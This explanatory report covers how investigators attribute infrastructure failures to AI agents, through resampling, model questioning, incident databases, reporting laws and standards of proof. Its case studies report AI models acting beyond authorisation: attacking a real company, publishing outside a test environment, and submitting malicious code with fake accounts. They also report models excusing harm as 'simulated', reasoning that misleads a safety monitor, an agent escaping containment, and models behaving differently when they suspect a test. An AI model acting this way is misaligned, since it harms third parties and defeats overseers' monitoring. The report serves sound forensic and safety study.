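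Persuasive reasoning can mislead readers, including other AI systems. A monitor that Anthropic uses to look for dangerous behaviour flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the chain of thought, and about 50% when given only the actions and their results. But the monitor caught the incident involving the internal research model only because the model had written down the harm it was doing. An investigator should therefore first read a transcript with the reasoning removed, note what looks harmful, and then read it again in full.

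### Questioning the model afterwards

Investigators can also cut off a transcript at a chosen point, insert a question and see how a copy of the model answers. Unlike a human witness, the copy has no memory of the event beyond the transcript, so its explanation may be only an inference from the same text that the investigators are reading.

Mythos 5's answers depended on when and how it was asked. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published, almost none did. Across the whole transcript, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and 27% when the question came as a private note that no operator would read. When it conceded a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or narrowed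 its actions in only 7%.

Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation to access the real company's system. When it was then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, it answered every time that it had none. These answers can't establish what the model was relying on when it attacked, but they suggest that it could have worked out that it had no authorisation if something had prompted it to check.

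### Resampling as a but-for test

Investigators can use resampling to apply the but-for test to a model's decision without relying on the model's self-reports. They re-run the model many times from a chosen point in a transcript, with or without edits, and count how often it takes the same action. If changing one input makes the action rare, that is evidence that the action depended on that input.

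Suppose an agent opened a circuit breaker after reading a notice that the line was out of service. Investigators restore the transcript to the moment before the command and run the model 100 times, and it opens the breaker in 80 of those runs. They then correct the notice to list the line as live, change nothing else, and run the model another 100 times. This time it opens the breaker in 12 runs.

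The difference is 68 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100), or about 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58 to 78 points. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain a difference that large.

At these rates, if the same 100 runs could each receive either notice, 80 would open the breaker with the false notice and 12 with the correct one. At most 12 of the 80 would therefore have opened it anyway, and at least 68 opened it only because of the false notice. Since 68 is 85% of 80, the probability that the notice was a but-for cause of the real command is between 85% and 100%, if the replay is faithful. Sampling error could put the lower figure anywhere from about 74% to 91%. More runs would reduce that error but could not close the gap between 85% and 100%, because nobody can give the same run both notices.

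This result doesn't rule out other but-for causes besides the notice, and the agent's permission to operate the breaker is probably one. It also doesn't show that opening the breaker blacked out the city, which investigators need to test with the grid model. Nor does it show why the edit changed the agent's behaviour. The corrected notice might have worked partly because it was longer or more strongly worded, so investigators should also try an irrelevant edit of the same length and tone.

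A low repeat rate would not clear the system, because a model that does something disastrous 2% of the time will eventually do it if enough utilities use it. If the agent opens the breaker in 2 of 100 runs with the false notice and in none of 100 with the correct one, the real command was a rare output, and 200 runs are too few to tell whether the notice mattered.

### What resampling showed about the Claude models

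Resampling supported the written reasoning of Opus 4.7. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a registration record showing that the company was years old hardly changed this rate, which makes sense because the model had already described the company as real. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and altered nothing. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The attack therefore depended on the model's assumption that it was allowed to target the company, which it had hardly ever examined.

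Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. When given stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet was or might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, as before, so its stated belief evidently did not determine whether it acted. It stopped pursuing the original route only when the transcript included an explicit statement that the host was live and on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

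Reminders also lost their effect quickly. When a message limiting the task to named systems was the last thing in the transcript, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays. When three of its own turns came between the message and the decision, it stopped in 40%. So even if an operator shows investigators an instruction that forbade the harmful act, that instruction may have had little influence by the time the agent acted, perhaps hundreds of steps later.

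The internal research model is the clearest example of why a model shouldn't be judged by one run. Its decision to stop had looked like good news in July. When Anthropic replayed that moment for up to ten actions at a time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if runs that continue once tend to keep continuing, the attack might have gone on for as long as the system allowed. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

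### Looking inside the model and its training

A developer can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic used one tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences and another that measures how closely they resemble those that usually precede a given word. Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these the translation indicated that the environment was real. The second tool found signs of uncertainty slightly more often in sentences calling the environment simulated (11.6%) than in comparable sentences (8.2%). If these readings are right, the model was less certain that the environment was simulated than its text suggested. But the translations sometimes contain fabricated details, and Anthropic treats the evidence as weak. An outside investigator would need the model's weights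 as well as the transcript to repeat the analysis.

The search through training found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Mild versions of it appeared in about 2% to 3% of the model's training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not steadily rewarding them. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that a website was only simulated. The website really was simulated in those cases, so the model may have learned a habit that was harmless in simulation but dangerous outside it.

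One decision during training probably contributed. Anthropic had prepared tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. After the incidents, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with a broader set of such tasks. This copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released model averaged about 4.1. The comparison is a but-for test of the training, which few outside investigators could run. It doesn't measure the effect of the original decision, because the copy received more of these tasks than Anthropic had left out. Still, Anthropic now calls leaving out the original tasks a mistake.

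### Outside checks and simulated repeats

Anthropic was judging its own models, and it agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings. When it does, readers should check what it was allowed to publish, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate review, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

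The closest thing to an outside check comes from an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. During a July 2026 test in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

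Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resampled that attack for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm someone real. It still attacked in every run after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. These results agree with Anthropic's, which is good evidence that the model's stated beliefs are a poor guide to its actions. However, the two groups discussed their findings as they worked, and each was explaining a failure in tests it was responsible for.

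Both groups also built simulations to measure how often such behaviour occurs from a fresh start. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, including faking an identity, and built its simulation to provoke them. Mythos 5's rate was well above those of the newer Claude models in both studies, but the absolute rates depend heavily on the set-up.

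A simulation of this kind is evidence about what a model tends to do, which earlier sections called type causality. It can make the claim that the model acted badly on a given night more plausible, but an investigator still needs the transcript from that night. Anthropic's figures are also difficult to interpret because in every run with severe harm, the model had described at least part of its surroundings as fake, correctly in this case.

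### What weakens a replay

Language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so two runs from the same point soon diverge. Setting the randomness to zero does not fully prevent this. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition, which can change with the hardware and with how many requests the machine is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and therefore everything after it. An investigator should therefore expect to estimate how likely an act was, not to reproduce the original run word for word. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to record the random seed, the temperature (the setting that controls how random the draw is) and the exact version of the model and its surrounding code.

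When investigators replay an AI system's decision, the model version matters most. Anthropic gave several models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. On the next turn, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. If the company had retired Mythos 5 and kept only its successors, a replay would have made the harmful decision look like a rare anomaly.

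The surroundings will also have changed. Investigators can't let an agent attack a real company again, so in both studies another AI model simulated the replies from websites and other tools. These replies may lack some detail that mattered. A replay that starts late in a transcript also includes the agent's earlier actions and bad decisions, so it may overstate how often the agent would have reached that point. Starting replays from several points helps. If an agent opens a breaker in 80% of replays from the last step but in 5% of replays from the beginning, the steps in between deserve attention.

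Some models treat a replay as a possible test and may behave differently because of it. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so the researchers left the model out of their analysis of the replayed incident. A model may act more recklessly than it did on the day if it treats nothing as real, or more carefully if it treats the replay as a test of its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the newer Claude models' better behaviour came from treating the situation as a possible test. The problem is growing, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties people rely on to oversee agents and to understand incidents afterwards are weakening.

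### Finding the faulty step automatically

The Mythos 5 transcript contained 1,881 actions, and a system of many agents can produce far more, so investigators may naturally ask another model to find where things went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested three ways of doing this on logs of failed tasks. The model either read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it noticed an error, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half it judged to contain the error. The highest accuracy for naming the responsible agent was 53.5%, and the highest for naming the exact step was 14.2%.

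Models have improved greatly since then, which makes errors in the halving method less likely, but a single error still ruins the search. A log of 1,881 steps needs about 11 halvings, so a model that is right 90% of the time at each halving will find the right step only about 31% of the time. Scores for naming the agent can also make a method look better than it is. With three agents in a log, a random guess is right a third of the time, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can name the right agent while choosing the wrong one of its many steps.

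Researchers also disagree about which step counts as the faulty one. The mechanistic study defines it as the earliest step whose error made the system fail. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. Suppose one agent misreads a meter at step 5, a second agent fails to check the reading at step 9, and a third opens a breaker at step 12. The faulty step is step 5 under the first definition but may be step 12 under the second, because until then somebody could still have caught the mistake.

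Investigators can estimate how much each step raised the risk of failure by resampling, which means replaying the run many times from different points. If 10% of replays fail when they start before step 5, 60% when they start just after it, 95% after step 9 and all of them after step 12, an investigator can report that step 5 raised the risk from 10% to 60%, and do the same for later steps. Replaying every step of a long log would take a lot of computing, so it makes sense to have a model propose a few suspicious steps and then test those by resampling. People should read the steps too. Anthropic relied on models to classify most of its results, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient in one condition usually errs the same way in the other.

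### Forecasting and control models

Much of the AI in infrastructure isn't built on language models. A model that forecasts demand or adjusts voltages has no chain of thought to read and cannot answer questions, but it is often much easier to rerun. Given the same weights and inputs, many of these models return the same output each time, apart from rounding differences.

Suppose a model forecast that customers would use 28,000 MW one evening, and they used 31,000. Investigators first rerun the model with the recorded inputs. If the rerun doesn't produce 28,000, they have the wrong version of the model or an incomplete set of inputs, and should find out which before continuing. If it does, they can correct one input at a time. They find that the temperature feed had frozen at noon, and correcting it raises the forecast to 30,800. The frozen feed therefore accounts for 2,800 MW of the 3,000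 MW error. The fault lay in the data the model received, so replacing the model would not have helped, although one that rejected stale readings might have.

Correcting inputs one at a time can mislead investigators when those inputs normally change together. A midsummer temperature combined with midwinter sunshine, for example, is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may mean very little. Investigators should change such inputs together and also compare the original inputs with the training data. If the evening of the failure was far hotter than any in the training data, that may explain a bad forecast even though every sensor worked.

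Controllers are harder to investigate because their actions change their later inputs. If investigators alter a controller's first action and then feed it the voltages recorded during the rest of the day, those voltages will still reflect the original action. They need to run the controller together with a model of the grid, like the one that reproduced the Spanish blackout. If the controller still disconnects the power stations when every input is correct, investigators should look at what its training rewarded. If it was penalized for every second of high voltage but not for cutting off customers, it may have learned to disconnect the stations.

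## Using AI incident databases for precedents and base rates

An investigator who suspects that a controller learned to disconnect power stations can search public AI incident databases for cases where other controllers did the same. These databases leave out most of the failures an investigator would need to count, so they can't be used to calculate the base rate, which is how often AI causes failures of this kind.

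### What counts as an AI incident

The most influential definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. As Ezell and colleagues quote it, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
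- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is an AI hazard.

The word "indirectly" makes this definition very broad. If a bank's systems fail after staff rush to fix a flaw that a model found, the outage would probably qualify. The definition also sets no minimum for how much the AI system contributed. That suits a collection meant for learning, but an investigator can conclude from an entry only that someone judged AI to be involved somewhere in the chain of events.

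### Who enters the cases

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone and covers "harms or near harms". Editors group reports about the same event, mostly news articles, under a numbered incident. The numbers had reached at least 1828 by mid-November 2026. Each entry names the organisations that allegedly developed and deployed the system and those that it allegedly harmed. Researchers have coded some entries using a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, under which they judge whether the harm might not have occurred if the technology had acted differently. This is close to a but-for test, but the coders have to rely largely on press reports.

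The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to collect news articles, group those about the same event, and write a summary, a label and a reason for the label. The monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards on 12 November 2026 and about 19,533 on 2 December, an increase of roughly 30 a day. Its codes cover details including the industry, the type of harm and the system's level of autonomy, but not the strength of the evidence that AI was the cause. The OECD warns readers not to present the monitor's contents as its official views.

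Researchers at MIT run a tracker that uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database under five schemes. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the tracker adds no cases of its own, and nobody manually reviews the classifications. The researchers have begun comparing eight models with human experts to find out how reliable the classifications are.

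AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent collection that began in 2019 and relies on public information. It covers fixed-rule automation as well as AI, so an investigator has to check what kind of software each entry concerns.

The databases overlap heavily. One newspaper article can produce an entry in all of them, so finding the same claim in several does not by itself corroborate it.

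### How strong the evidence is

The OECD's monitor tags entries by industry, but its finance and energy tags are a poor guide to failures in those sectors. Of 34 recent entries the OECD displayed on 12 November and 2 December 2026, six carried one of these tags. Five recorded forecasts, warnings or precautions, such as a Danish central bank's warning about AI-driven cyberattacks and Norway's limits on new data centres. The sixth concerned a man who used ChatGPT to forge a £154 million takeover bid. None of the 34 described the failure of a power grid, a market or a communications network. None of the titles of Incidents 1471 to 1592 in the AI Incident Database describes such a failure either.

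Many entries about outages concern an AI service that stopped working, rather than an AI system that caused an outage. OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) covers a failure that affected many users on 19 July 2026. The monitor's software attributed the failure to a malfunction of the AI system, although users had reported errors such as "502 Bad Gateway", which ordinary server trouble can produce. Six days later, in OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), the software classified a similar outage as causing no harm under the definition. An investigator's count of AI-related outages would therefore depend on how the software happened to classify each one.

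The monitor's software also attributed a disputed outage at Amazon to an AI system. Amazon blamed user error, and Capacity quotes a statement that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, requests authorisation by default before taking any action. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) nevertheless attributes the 13-hour outage to a malfunction of Kiro and calls the agent's autonomous actions central. That may be right, but the software had only news reports as evidence.

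Some entries have more basic faults. OECD's *Microsoft AI Incidents* (2025) combines an outage that followed a change to Microsoft's internet address records with an unrelated case of hackers misusing the company's AI tools. An attack on Canadian government networks appears in two entries dated 1 December 2026, one of which also covers a test on a simulated British network. The monitor also includes an emergency landing in Colorado in which Garmin's Autoland system safely landed an aircraft after its cabin lost pressure (OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025)). Autoland prevented harm in that case, and it may be fixed-rule automation rather than AI.

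### How the databases handled July and November 2026

The entries on the July intrusion at Hugging Face rest on much better evidence, because both Hugging Face and OpenAI published accounts of it. The AI Incident Database created its entry on 22 July, the day after OpenAI took responsibility. That entry, *Incident 1604*, now collects 12 reports, including statements from both companies and a technical reconstruction from September. The editor has added dated notes and marked some of the agents' attempted actions as unconfirmed.

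Even here, an investigator should follow the links rather than rely on the coded fields. The list of implicated AI systems includes Hugging Face's own servers, which were the target. The editor inferred the incident date, 11 July, from Hugging Face's first statement. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) also dates the start of the attack to 11 July, but Hugging Face's later account dates it to 9 July. An investigator who searched server logs only from 11 July onwards would miss the first two days of the attack.

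Neither database appears to have an entry for the FAA's ground stop of 13 November, although early coverage raised the possibility that AI was involved. Days earlier, the FAA had extended SMART, an AI tool that helps controllers reduce delays, from Washington to the whole country. Tangermann (2026), in *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*, asked on the afternoon of the ground stop whether the timing was a coincidence, and reported that Mullin's department was looking into it. Officials and the tool's supplier denied any connection, according to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026).

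On the evidence so far, it makes sense to leave the ground stop out of the collections, but omitting such cases means the collections can't supply a base rate. To estimate how often AI causes network failures, an investigator would need the cases in which people suspected AI and found another cause, and there is little reason to include those in a collection of AI incidents.

### What an investigator can take from an entry

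Incident databases are usually most useful for finding known ways that systems fail, so it is better to search them by mechanism than by industry. For example, if a grid controller acted on an instruction that an outsider had hidden in a maintenance report, the closest precedent may be Incident 1556 in the AI Incident Database, in which someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. If an agent kept going after an operator told it to stop, Incident 1542 is relevant. In that case, an agent reportedly tried to delete a researcher's emails despite commands to stop.

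A precedent shows that a mechanism is possible and suggests what evidence to look for. In the Morse code case, an investigator would want to know whether the bot's filters had examined the decoded text or only the dots and dashes, then check the grid controller for the same gap. The database entry also names people and companies who may have kept records, but it seldom includes the records themselves. Ezell and colleagues point out that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, without which it is hard to tell why an attack worked.

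Databases can also help show that a fault was already known. If five entries describe the same failure in one supplier's product, the investigator should ask the supplier when it learned of the incidents and what it changed.

### Why the entries do not give a rate

The number of entries depends heavily on what journalists cover and what editors look for. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and the titles of at least 15 concern Kosovo. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) attributes this cluster to his search of Kosovo's media for earlier cases, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The database had added 109 incidents in the previous three months, and Atherton writes that many of them came from a similar search of Balkan media. The increase to 148 is therefore weak evidence that AI became more harmful.

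A bigger problem is that AI incident databases leave out failures that nobody links to AI. Suppose a region has 200 large grid failures in ten years and AI contributes to four. Journalists notice AI's role in three of those and wrongly suspect it in two others. The database would then hold five grid failures, all linked to AI, although AI contributed to only 2% of the region's failures.

An investigator might want a rate per system, such as failures per thousand AI controllers per year. That requires a count of the controllers in use, which none of the incident databases has. The OECD's monitor plots incidents as a percentage of all AI events in the news. That percentage has fallen, but this could be because journalists were writing more about AI company profits.

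Near misses are also scarce in these databases, because an AI controller that nearly causes a blackout rarely makes the news. Some are recorded, such as Incident 1828, in which agents attempted exploits on the website of the research group Epoch AI during a safety test in October 2026. That incident is in the database because Epoch published a report.

Aviation deliberately collects reports of near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally doesn't use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. In Europe, Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with protection for those who report, as Pustozerova and colleagues note.

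These schemes are very good at revealing hazards, but even they don't measure how common a hazard is, and NASA warns against using its voluntary reports to estimate this. Aviation gets its accident rates from mandatory accident reports and records of hours flown. The nearest equivalent for infrastructure would be for regulators to add two questions to the outage reports they already receive, asking whether an AI system was in the causal chain and how the company established this. Regulators could then count failures with and without AI from the same reports.

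### What the law requires companies to report

Several laws now require reports that could be better evidence than news articles, though not all of them ask for a causal analysis.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Causal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems | 15 days in general; 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, the provider must investigate |
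| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents with the most capable models | 2 days for the same kind of disruption | Yes, including root causes |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, a short description |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents with frontier models | 72 hours | No, a short description |
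| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Substantial cyber incidents | 72 hours | Partly: the flaws and methods that intruders used |
| US communications outage rules | Large network outages | Usually 2 hours for a first notice, 30 days for a final report | Yes, including the root cause |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act is the provision most relevant to a blackout. A provider must report an incident once it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and in any case within the deadline. It may send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which helps preserve evidence.

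The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues explain that an amendment has postponed the underlying requirements for high-risk systems. Those for safety components of electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027. It is unclear how many useful reports the article will produce before then, and some gaps will remain afterwards. A blackout that ends the next morning may not count as irreversible, and trading models are not on the list of high-risk uses. The duty to report also depends on harm, so a provider need not report that an attacker took control of an agent if nothing serious followed.

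The state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, cover a narrower set of systems. They apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, so they don't cover a utility's own forecasting model. SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

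Congress passed the federal cyber law in 2022 and left the details and starting date to a rule by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The law covers intrusions and similar attacks, so a company whose own AI controller sent a bad command would not have to report it. The communications outage rules do cover such a case because they apply whatever the cause. They are the best existing model for an AI question on an outage form, though the Federal Communications Commission treats the reports as confidential.

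After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator that will require companies to report AI incidents quickly, according to the OECD. Starting in 2027, California is due to publish yearly summaries of the incident reports it receives. The summaries will be anonymous and combine multiple reports, so an investigator looking for a precedent would still have to ask the state for the original report.

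## Weighing the evidence and wording the finding

According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), investigators' findings must hold up if challenged in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, regardless of any precedents they identify. How much proof they need depends on how people will use the finding.

### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be before accepting a disputed claim. Civil courts in Britain, Australia and many other countries use the balance of probabilities, which means the claim must be more likely true than false. American courts call this the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because a wrongful conviction does so much harm. Some American civil cases use a standard in between, called clear and convincing evidence.

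Courts are reluctant to put numbers on standards of proof. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) cites American research in which people placed preponderance of the evidence at or just above 50%, clear and convincing evidence at about 66%, and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90% or more.

A probability above 50% isn't always enough to establish cause, even in a civil case. The ATSB points out that if one manufacturing fault causes 51% of the failures of a type of engine, that alone does not show that it caused the next one. An investigator also needs evidence linking the fault to the particular engine that failed. Australian courts expect better evidence for more serious accusations, a principle known as the Briginshaw scale after a 1938 case. On the more widely accepted reading, the threshold stays at the balance of probabilities,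 but indirect or imprecise evidence may not be enough to meet it when the accusation is serious.

The ATSB's standard for findings in its own reports is "probably", which it defines as more than 66% likely. It considered a standard near certainty too high, because its reports would then leave out most of the organisational problems worth fixing. It applies the standard separately to each link in a chain of causes. Suppose poor training probably led to a wrong setting, the setting probably led an AI agent to send a bad command, and the command probably caused a blackout. If each link has a 70% chance of being real, independently of the others, the whole chain has about a 34% chance. The training could appear in a safety report as a contributing factor, but a court would need more evidence to find that it caused the blackout.

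In the United States, the NTSB's "probable cause" is a less consistent standard. The ATSB quotes a review that found that the NTSB and the parties to its investigations demanded more certainty when an accident attracted more attention.

### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies have to use fixed terms for likelihood, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets in ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* uses a list taken from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The table matches the nearest terms from the two lists.

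| Term | US intelligence | ATSB |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 99% or more |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90% or more |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | 66% or more |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 33% or less |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 10% or less |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 1% or less |

An American intelligence analyst would call a claim with a probability of 87% "very likely", but an Australian accident investigator would call it only "likely", so printing the number beside the word is safer.

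Confidence, as distinct from likelihood, describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, or have little confidence in an estimate of 87% that depends on a few guesses. The distinction took time to establish. A paper from the National Intelligence University says that agencies in the early 2000s often stated confidence levels without defining them, including in the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Analysts now have to state their main assumptions, the plausible alternatives and what new evidence would change their judgment.

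The ATSB's 66% threshold suits a safety report, because a mistaken finding usually leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary repair. A lawsuit for damages needs proof on the balance of probabilities. The same threshold, with the stronger evidence that Briginshaw requires, seems fair for a regulator's fine, while clear and convincing evidence would be better for revoking a company's licence. A prison sentence requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

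The intelligence terms suit a public accusation against a state, since other governments need to know both how likely the claim is and how good the evidence is. The directive sets no minimum likelihood or confidence for making one. A government would be wise to wait until it is almost certain and has high confidence, because a false accusation could start a conflict.

### A worked example with a shared account

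In this invented case, a utility uses an AI agent to adjust setpoints, the output levels that its control system tells power stations to produce. The agent and two human operators share one account. At 18:42 the account cuts the setpoints of six power stations within nine seconds, and the region blacks out. The investigators consider four explanations for where the commands came from:

- Agent error: the agent sent them by mistake.
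- Operator error: one of the two operators sent them by mistake.
- Intruder: somebody else used the account.
- Equipment fault: a faulty control computer generated them or repeated old ones.

The investigators cannot get starting probabilities from the incident databases, so they ask similar utilities about harmful setpoint changes. They find 20 whose cause is known. Operators caused eight, agents six, faulty equipment five and intruders one. The starting probabilities are therefore 40% for operator error, 30% for agent error, 25% for an equipment fault and 5% for an intruder. These figures are rough because 20 cases is a small sample and some utilities may use their agents more than others.

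The investigators then estimate how probable each clue is under each explanation, compared with operator error.

Entering six setpoints by hand usually takes a minute or more, though an operator can prepare them in advance. The investigators judge the nine-second burst of commands to be eight times as probable if the agent sent them as if an operator did. The ratio is six for an intruder and two for an equipment failure.

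In the transcript, the agent reads a notice that wrongly lists a power line as out of service, then writes that output nearby should fall. The transcript ends before the agent issues any command. The operators had seen the same notice and could have made the same mistake, so the investigators use a ratio of only 3 for the agent. They use 0.5 for an intruder and for an equipment fault, because the notice would then be a coincidence.

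The access log, which records which computers used the account, has a gap from 18:31 to 18:44. Intruders sometimes delete logs and this one rarely fails, so the gap is 10 times as likely if there was an intruder as under the other explanations.

The investigators replay the incident by restarting the agent from its last saved step 100 times, and it cuts the six setpoints in 84 of the runs. They give this result a ratio of 2 in favour of the agent as the cause.

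To combine the clues, the investigators multiply each starting weight by its ratios, then divide by the total.

| | Agent error | Operator error | Intruder | Equipment fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight (past cases) | 6 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Timing | × 8 | × 1 | × 6 | × 2 |
| Transcript | × 3 | × 1 | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Gap in access log | × 1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 1 |
| Replay | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
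| Final weight | 288 | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Probability | 87.0% | 2.4% | 9.1% | 1.5% |

The probability of agent error starts at 30%, rises to 67% after the timing and 90% after the transcript, then falls to 77% because of the gap. The final weights add up to 331, of which agent error has 288, so its probability ends at 87%.

The replay has a ratio of only 2 because it starts from the transcript, so the two clues are not independent. Suppose the investigators had tested the method on past incidents with known causes, and replays gave a result this strong in 80% of the incidents that an agent had caused and 10% of the others, a ratio of 8. In incidents where the transcript already contained a plan to act, the figures were 90% and 45%, a ratio of 2, because an agent that has written down a plan usually carries it out. The ratio of 2 is the right one to use after the transcript, since using 8 would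 count the plan twice. With a ratio of 8, the agent's weight would be 1,152 out of 1,195, or 96%, and the finding would move from "very likely" to "almost certain" in the American terms.

The starting probabilities matter too. In the next table they are in the order agent, operator, intruder, equipment.

| Starting assumption | Starting probabilities | Agent error, final | Intruder, final |
|---|---|---|---|
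| Past cases | 30, 40, 5, 25 | 87% | 9% |
| All equally likely | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 60% | 38% |
| Recent warning about intruders | 25, 35, 20, 20 | 65% | 32% |
| Agent has been very reliable | 10, 50, 5, 35 | 67% | 21% |
| Agent has often made errors | 60, 20, 5, 15 | 94% | 5% |

Agent error is the most probable explanation in every row, but in two rows it falls short of the ATSB's 66%. The weak point is that the four clues barely distinguish agent error from an intruder. Together they multiply the agent's weight by 48 and the intruder's by 30. More replays would not help much. A record that an intruder using the account could not have produced would help more, such as a log on the agent developer's own servers showing the six commands leaving the agent. If such a log were 50 times as probable under agent error as under any other explanation, agent error would reach at least 98% in every row.

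Investigators can seldom measure such ratios, and the ATSB says the available evidence rarely allows mathematical probabilities. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows which assumptions the answer depends on. But it assumes that one of the four explanations is right, and the true one may be missing, as it was at Hugging Face.

They also need to establish that the commands caused the blackout. If a grid model gives a 90% chance that the region would have kept power without them, the probability that the agent's error was a but-for cause is 0.87 × 0.90, or about 78%.

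### When a record is missing

The more reliably a log records an agent's commands, the more strongly a missing command suggests that the agent didn't send it. Suppose tests show that a log captures 95% of an agent's commands, and the log is intact but doesn't contain the command in question. Its absence is 20 times as probable if something else sent the command (100%) as if the agent did (5%). If the log captures only half of the agent's commands, the ratio is 2. If logging was switched off, the absence isn't evidence either way.

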